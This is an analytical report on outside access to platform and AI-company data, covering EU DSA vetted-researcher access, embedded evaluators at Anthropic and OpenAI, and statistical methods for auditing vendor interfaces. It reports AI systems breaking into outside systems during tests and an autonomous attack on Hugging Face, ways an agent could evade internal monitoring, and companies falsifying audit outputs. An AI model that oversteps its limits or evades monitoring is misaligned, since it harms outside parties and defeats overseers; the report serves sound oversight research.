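*Can we fix access to platform data*, an article in Internet Policy Review, notes that Twitter was overrepresented in social media research because its free access was so convenient. The paid access that replaced it costs researchers "hundreds of dollars a month", according to Duncan Allen of the non-profit Democracy Reporting International in a July 2026 WIRED story, *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

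Reuters reported in November 2023 on a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran after the change. Researchers listed 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. These figures include only the projects that respondents chose to mention. Some researchers also cited a fear of being sued by X, so the price of data wasn't the only cause of the disruption. No similar count seems to exist for CrowdTangle.

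Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Content Library. A spokesperson told WIRED that CrowdTangle had covered only a fraction of the company's public data, while the library also covers Threads and WhatsApp channels and is open to non-profit researchers, including journalists who qualify. The claim about coverage is plausible, since the minimum is now 100 followers. However, weekly quotas and a controlled computing environment make the library less convenient to use. Researchers who had built studies around CrowdTangle also had to apply again and rewrite their code, much as Ember's users would have to do for Silico.

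### How a researcher gets data under Article 40

Companies could close these tools because they had offered them voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) changed this for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a service breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they apply to the platform itself for data that is already public on its site. The TikTok and Meta tools are the companies' way of meeting this duty. Article 40(4) goes further and covers non-public data, such as records of what the platform recommended to people or internal documents. For this, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains, national authorities vet the researchers instead of the platforms.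 The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules, which came into force on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. A request for non-public data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, naming one platform, the data and the "systemic risk" to be studied. The Act's list of such risks includes illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.
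2. The application goes either to the Digital Services Coordinator in the researcher's own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. Each member state has a coordinator, and Ireland's handles most large platforms.
3. A coordinator in the researcher's own country can give only an initial opinion. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether to make the person a vetted researcher. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, show that they need it and publish their results free of charge.
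4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides.
6. The researcher and the platform sign agreements, and the researcher gets access. For sensitive data, this may mean working in a secure environment from which the data can't be copied.

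A platform therefore can't simply refuse a vetted researcher, but it can slow the process. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists mediation as a step between the request and access. According to the briefing, a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits. The coordinator can also withdraw access later.

Applicants have to describe data they have never seen. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) argues that researchers without access may not know what to ask for. To address this, the delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. Katrin Weller, a data access specialist at the German research institute GESIS, told a conference in September 2026 that these catalogues were still superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services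 Act* (Bruns, 2026). Ember's users had a similar difficulty, since they could ask Goodfire for a missing feature only if they suspected it existed.

### The first requests for non-public data

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet received data but that regulators were getting closer to granting access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller said coordinators had still not approved anyone.

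Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, made in the scheme's first week, for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Weller's statement is later and fits the Commission's account, so AlgorithmWatch was probably still waiting.

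In *If at first you don't succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data was refused. They wanted to know how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, they applied for public posts that TikTok's API had failed to supply, and for non-public material such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The refusal came on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the period the rules allow.

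Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decided that the applicants had failed on five of seven points. It found that they hadn't proved they were eligible researchers, shown enough independence from commercial interests or met the security requirements. They also hadn't justified the data and dates they wanted, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal data. The failure to prove eligibility looks odd, since they work full-time at two Dutch universities. But they had applied through the Dutch coordinator, and their supporting documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* now states that it assesses documents only in English or Irish.

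The regulator denied this request, although the WIRED story says TikTok did. This matters for judging the scheme, because TikTok hadn't yet had a chance to obstruct the study, if it wanted to. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They applied before much of the guidance existed and treated the application like one for a research grant, when it was a legal filing that someone could challenge in court. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That will be harder for small institutions and for teams spread over several universities, which would need contracts with each other about security and liability.

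They also expect that researchers who get access would be forbidden by contract to share the data outside their team, so a journal's reviewers couldn't check the analysis. Readers could then have to rely on the platform for the data and on a single team for everything else.

There is little systematic evidence on how applicants have fared. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) covers the platforms and data researchers hoped to study and the obstacles they expected. The survey took place before the scheme opened, so the answers describe plans and expectations rather than experience.

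### Disputes and fines over public data

Researchers who ask platforms for public data have had more success, though it varies widely by company. The DSA40 Collaboratory, a German initiative, tracks applications that researchers report to it. By July 2026 it had recorded 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. L. K. Seiling, who coordinates the initiative, told WIRED that the true rejection rate is probably higher because reporting is voluntary. The sample is also small, given that TikTok says it approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025 alone.

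In April 2024, Democracy Reporting International asked X for data to study political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, the organisation sued in February 2025, and a court ruled that X should have granted access. X then refused a second request, about Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the researchers should have sued in Ireland, where X has its EU base, but they won on appeal. A right to data is of limited use for studying an election if researchers must sue to enforce it, because the vote may be over before the court rules.

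The Commission can act on behalf of researchers as a group. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report that €40 million was for failures in giving researchers access to data. X had defined eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly and set tight limits on how much data researchers could get and for how long. X appealed in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and alleging violations of its right to a defence.

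In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to provide the data for free, decide on applications faster and lift restrictions on scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. It has six months to do so. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

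The promise on scraping may matter most, because scraping lets researchers check whether the official tool is accurate, while better application forms just give more of them access to it. However, Allen points out that scraping can't capture an account's full list of followers, which researchers need to trace coordinated networks.

The Commission has also begun to look at the quality of the data. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings against two more companies, TikTok and Meta, objecting to burdensome procedures and to tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok says it considers its tools compliant, and Meta calls its own the most comprehensive to date.

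Article 40 gives researchers a right to request data and a regulator to turn to when a company refuses, but it does less to ensure that the data is accurate. No step from application to access requires anyone to compare the data a platform provides with its internal records. The Commission can demand information and open an investigation, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem. So far, those reasons have mostly come from researchers who could check the data against another source.

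### Why activations are harder to check than posts

Social media platforms show posts to the public, so researchers can compare the posts supplied by any research tool with what users see. Bekavac and Mayer needed only two accounts and some software to find what was missing from the tool's data. Researchers can also compare the text an AI model writes with a public version, as Wang and colleagues did when they put the same questions to an API and a chat product.

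Activations have no public copy that outsiders can check. The vendor's servers compute them, use them to produce the next token and normally discard them, without ever sending them to a user's browser. If the vendor of a closed model left half of the active features out of every reading, as Facebook left half of its US users out of its data for researchers, an outsider could not open an account and count the missing features. Researchers learned how much Goodfire had removed from Ember's SAEs because Goodfire published the percentages, whereas Bekavac and Mayer could work out the effect of Meta's follower rule on Instagram from their own recordings.

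Much of the non-public data under Article 40(4) is equally hard to check. A researcher who receives TikTok's internal record of which posts its moderators limited would have little to compare it with. AlgorithmWatch is better placed to check Google's traffic figures, because news sites keep their own logs of visitors who arrive from Google. If Google's figures showed steady traffic while many publishers recorded a steep fall, the discrepancy would need an explanation. Outside researchers have no comparable records for checking the activations a model vendor reports.

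A false feature reading would be easier to disprove than a false record of a social media feed, but only for someone to whom the vendor or a regulator gives access to the weights. An inspector with that access could recompute a disputed reading years later, if the vendor had kept the checkpoint, the SAE and the software. Nobody can recreate the feeds that Facebook's users saw in November 2020, because a feed depends on what millions of people posted that day and on an algorithm that may have changed since.

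Article 40 may soon test how far a regulator can go. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its web search has 159.1 million users in the EU. The obligations apply to OpenAI from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may also have to assess risks from the chat function, as a system related to the search engine. They also argue that the underlying model's design matters because it affects which sources people see.

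A researcher could try to request activations through the EU scheme, for example to study how the model chooses between news sources. The application would have to show that the activations are necessary for studying a risk to the EU and that transcripts wouldn't be enough. OpenAI could object that the activations would expose trade secrets, a fair argument given that outsiders have already recovered part of a model through an API. If the coordinator approved the request anyway, OpenAI would still run the model and compute the activations.

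## Evaluators admitted by AI companies: what they could see and publish

A few outside organisations now work inside AI companies under agreements that give them far more access than any public API. These embedded evaluators can read internal records and test models that the public has never used. Each agreement also sets what they may publish, which determines how much of their evidence others can examine.

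The arrangements are a few months old. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Goodfire, and two other AI research groups, Apollo Research and Transluce.

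### The terms compared

Outside access could be narrow before these agreements. In August 2026, three outside researchers had six days to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

The table sets that investigation beside the five newer arrangements. Dashes mark terms not covered here.

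| Arrangement | Systems reached | Use of internals | Whose tools | Redaction | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | Evidence on seven agreed questions | No new readings, as they could not run the main model | — | — | — | — |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Internal tools and information, on site | — | Anthropic's equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require some, but has no veto | — | None |
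| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Selected training checkpoints | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can request one | — |
| METR at OpenAI, November | Transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from that run's checkpoints | METR designs its own searches and experiments | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | None |
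| Transluce at OpenAI, November | A handful of models, selected internal tests, old transcripts and safety documents | None listed, though it can read models' raw reasoning | Some of its own, on OpenAI's devices | Non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | OpenAI sees the report before release | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Training runs | Yes, this is the main work | Goodfire's own platform | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | — |

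The loss of the main model mattered a good deal in the Hugging Face case. Researchers can use logs to see what an agent did, but to find out why, they would want to replay the episode with one thing changed, such as an instruction or a password left in reach, and see whether the agent attacks again.

Anthropic gave up its veto in October, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is an improvement for readers, because a company with a veto can suppress an unfavourable report without anyone outside knowing it existed. With redactions, readers still get a report, and METR has the right to state whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed.

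Under an unusual rule at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rule. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

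Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the agreements. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The biggest restriction is that Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released models. If only the internal model deceived its testers, Transluce could not report the deception publicly. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would still see the withheld results.

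Goodfire's assignment is the closest to hosted feature tools. Goodfire ran both the model and the tool for Ember, but at OpenAI it brings its own tool, so the company that owns the model doesn't write the software used to inspect it. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

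### What the access has produced

OpenAI's pilots have barely begun, so most of the results come from METR's earlier and separate work with the companies. One of the most useful results came before METR had read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), and a second pass, using Claude, found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic might not have looked at the transcripts containing the fourth incident if it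 hadn't had to prepare files for METR.

For METR's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent inside the company could escape notice. They found several, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. Querying a public API could not have revealed this gap, because it was in the company's procedures. METR reported the gap in October 2026, and OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models.

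For a third project, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

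METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently.

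The project also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic wrote in the private version that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate for a speed-up of 1.97, but someone who read only that statement could easily have imagined a much smaller one, such as 1.3.

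A factor of 2 matters because it affects when Anthropic should treat automated research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Earlier reviews had less access but still led to changes. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that were not public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A review with no embedded staff can therefore be valuable if the reviewers can ask questions and the company has to answer them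 in writing.

### A conclusion based on examples the public can't see

In October 2026, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, the section on misalignment, which means a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to limited model capabilities, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

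*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, not on embedded work. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers therefore have METR's full judgement without the examples behind part of it.

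The judgement about monitoring is easier to trust than most conclusions based on private evidence, because it was unfavourable to Anthropic, which supplied the evidence and could have blocked publication. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to invent examples of its own weaknesses. A reader can reasonably infer that the private report contained something that would make a careful expert more worried, and that the public version made the monitoring look better than it was.

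A reader can't tell how serious the problem was. The examples might show one monitor missing a minor rule violation, or several monitors missing something serious. A reader also can't tell whether the examples were typical, because Anthropic chose what to put in the report and METR saw nothing else. Nor can the examples be used to compare companies, since a competitor with worse monitoring and a vaguer internal report would have given its reviewers less to object to.

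The agreement that risk was low deserves more caution, because METR wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that reviewers conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also conclude "low" 10% of the time when the risk is high, their verdict cuts the reader's estimate from 20% to about 3%. If they wrongly conclude "low" 60% of the time, the same verdict cuts it only to about 14%.

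Public evidence can fill part of the gap. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could observe this track record, and it supported the conclusion more than some of the report's own subclaims, which METR considered weak. Evaluators don't have this evidence for a model that only the company's staff have used.

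### The dispute over access and independence

In September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
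2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding doesn't dry up because of them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

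Some signatories lead or work for evaluation groups, including Transluce and METR, which would benefit if companies adopted the conditions. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and most resemble what people expect of a financial auditor.

OpenAI's agreements meet some of these conditions. It admitted four organisations, and Transluce and METR take no payment. The agreements clearly fall short of the fifth condition, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation,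 which would probably deter a worried employee.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge. Based on the published terms, he is right that the pilots fall short of the pledge. Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it.

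Apollo has argued for much more access than it got. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before its pilot, it pointed out that outsiders usually tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a dangerous model may have been working inside the company for months. Many risks also depend on procedures that a test of the model can't examine, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Apollo holds that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The unmonitored training runs at OpenAI are good evidence for the point about procedures.

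Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on access could leave Apollo unable to answer these questions. The third looks especially vulnerable, because finding no subversion in the records is weak evidence if OpenAI chose which records Apollo saw.

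Wider access alone wouldn't be enough, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure these promises produce useful results. The agents in *AuditBench* had features that pointed to a model's hidden flaw but failed to follow them up. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. To get evidence from access, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. A claim such as "our monitors cover every internal agent" is easier to refute than a general assurance of safety, and readers can tell what the evaluator tested even if some of the evidence stays private.

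Other critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with bank supervisors also fails on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

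METR can partly answer these objections. It is funded by donations and takes no compensation for risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Its reviews have also criticised Anthropic repeatedly and in detail, which suggests that it does more than lend Anthropic its name. The objection about authority still holds, because METR could complain publicly if Anthropic ended the arrangement but could not continue its work there.

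The companies' main argument for limits is that some information would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic cites details of computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and presents embedded evaluators as a way to be accountable without publishing them. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but counted both incidents as near misses.

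These risks justify making evaluators work on site and on company devices, but they are a weaker reason for limiting what evaluators can look at. Keeping training secrets out of a published report is easier to defend. But much of the evidence about how fast a company is moving could help a competitor, so the commercial reason for redaction is strongest for the information the public has most interest in knowing.

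### Researchers without an agreement

Most people who study AI models will never work inside an AI company, but they can use the public API or apply to a company for support. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved researchers API credits. Credits pay for more queries, but researchers see only what a paying customer would see, and the company decides which projects to support.

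Usage terms also restrict what these researchers can test. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to bypass its safety mitigations, but testing whether a safeguard works requires trying to bypass it. An automated filter can't distinguish such a test from an attack, so the researcher could lose the account they need to study the system. Anthropic's refusals of requests for Claude's raw reasoning raise the same problem, since a safety researcher and somebody copying the model would send similar requests.

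In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such research, or gives them a fair way to appeal. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, to keep companies from protecting only researchers they like.

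A company gives up far less by offering a safe harbour than by hosting an embedded team, because it doesn't have to reveal anything new. For the same reason, a safe harbour does little to help researchers study internals. If a researcher found that an API hid certain features, the safe harbour would protect the researcher but wouldn't require the company to reveal the features.

### What the law requires

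The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than either company's voluntary programme. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to models that pose systemic risks, addresses outside evaluators in two places.

Before release, signatories must test the model themselves and have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

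After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chains of thought where they exist, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code's safe harbour bars signatories from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators who avoid disrupting the service, handle user data properly, don't use findings as threats and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are probably more useful to a university group than any of the embedded agreements, because they cover people the company hasn't invited into its offices. But they don't guarantee access to activations, and the company still writes the criteria for choosing among applicants. Researchers who used their right to apply for platform data under the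 EU's Digital Services Act found that it can take a long time to get any.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require them to give evaluators access, so a developer that involved none could comply by reporting that. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to describe their evaluations accurately.

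Three proposals in the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that runs its own evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. That would answer the complaint that a company can revoke an evaluator's access whenever it likes. It would help independent researchers less, because they couldn't check the government evaluators' private findings either.

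### A few insiders or many outsiders

Suppose, using invented figures, that an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and each of 100 outside researchers has a 2% chance. If the outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, which is higher than the embedded team's.

The calculation assumes that the flaw is visible from outside and that outsiders can fail to find it for different reasons. If the flaw lies in an unmonitored training run or an unreleased checkpoint, no number of outsiders can find it. If all 100 use the same feature tool and the vendor has removed the relevant features, they will all miss the flaw.

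The record fits this fairly well. Outsiders found the altered Llama endpoints, the relays that probably substituted cheaper models, and the omission of half of Facebook's US users from a dataset, all of which left traces in something they could compare. People with access to internal records found the fourth Claude incident, the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates, which outsiders would have had almost no chance of finding.

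Embedded teams are tiny. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, while these companies produce hundreds of millions of transcripts. METR also works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the public's view of both. When an embedded team reports a finding from redacted evidence, another team can repeat the analysis only if the company gives it access. A result that several university groups have reproduced on an open model is often narrower, but readers don't have to rely on one group's judgement.

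The AI Evaluator Forum treats embedding evaluators in companies as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, and the evidence supports that. If companies cut back what the public API returns because METR can now see the original data, the loss would outweigh the gain. Embedded evaluators could also make outsiders' work more reliable, for example by confirming that a public tool runs the checkpoint it names and returns the numbers the model produced. The assessments announced so far cover training, internal monitoring and the companies' own tests, so nobody has yet taken on these checks.

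## Methods for checking an interface without relying on the vendor's word

Outsiders caught several errors in social media research data by comparing it with what ordinary users saw. Researchers can check an AI vendor's interface the same way if they have something to compare its output with. Otherwise, they need a trusted party to rerun the model, or a vendor that supplies evidence they can test.

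### Comparing the interface with a second source

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues develop a statistical test that compares a company's audit API with a second source of its model's answers. In their setting, a regulator requires the company to provide the API, and the company may put a fairer model behind it than the one the public uses. They prove that an auditor with only the API can't detect this, because the company can choose answers that pass. The auditor therefore needs a second source that the company doesn't control or can't easily tailor to auditors, such as its public website.

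The two sources don't have to match exactly. Suppose the audit API has a field for gender, but the public form on a recruitment site asks only for a name. The auditor can guess gender from the last letter of the first name, a rule that was right for 94.2% of the French names in the study. Even if the company were honest, wrong guesses would cause mismatches 5.8% of the time, or in about 7 of 127 comparisons. To keep the rate of false accusations below 5%, the auditor would report manipulation only if there were more than 12 mismatches.

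If the company falsifies a share γ of its answers, and the guess is right with probability p, the chance of a mismatch becomes

γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

With γ = 0.32 and p = 0.942 this is about 34%, or 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an audit of a small model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive result only 24% as often as men. To appear to meet the required 80%, the simulated company had to flip about 32% of women's negative results. The auditor caught the company 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, and every time with about 340. According to the formula, 127 comparisons should have made detection nearly certain. The difference may be partly because the company flipped 32% of women's negative results, not 32% of all answers.

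The auditor has to measure p from independent data, such as a census. If the company supplies the figure, it can claim that the guesses are wrong 34% of the time, and its false answers will look like ordinary errors.

This method requires only extra queries, but it was tested on tabular data rather than on a language model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also argue that any difference between a social media API and the public site would immediately signal manipulation. Bekavac and Mayer's work on Instagram and TikTok shows that this is too strict, because differences also arise when users delete posts or platforms set minimum follower counts. A researcher should measure the normal rate of mismatches before accusing anyone of manipulation.

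Researchers can check a closed model's text against a second source, but not its activations, because no public copy of them exists. For example, they can compare a feature tool's unsteered replies with replies from the public API.

### Rerunning a sample of the readings

A trusted party that holds the weights, such as a regulator's inspector or an embedded evaluator, can recompute the readings. As with canary queries, if 1% of the readings are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. Those 300 checks work about as well for ten million readings as for ten thousand.

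Random checks depend on the vendor being unable to predict which readings the inspector will check, or to change them afterwards. The oblivious audits that Godinot and colleagues propose could help with both. Random checks are also unlikely to catch rare false readings. If only one reading in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding one, and a vendor might not need to falsify more than that to hide a single embarrassing feature. An inspector should therefore recompute every reading that a paper's main conclusion depends on, and use random checks for the rest.

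*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the computing power needed to rerun requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Rerunning 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, would take about three server CPUs, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the rounding of the vendor's chips. If 0.1% of requests were falsely reported, a day's reruns would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

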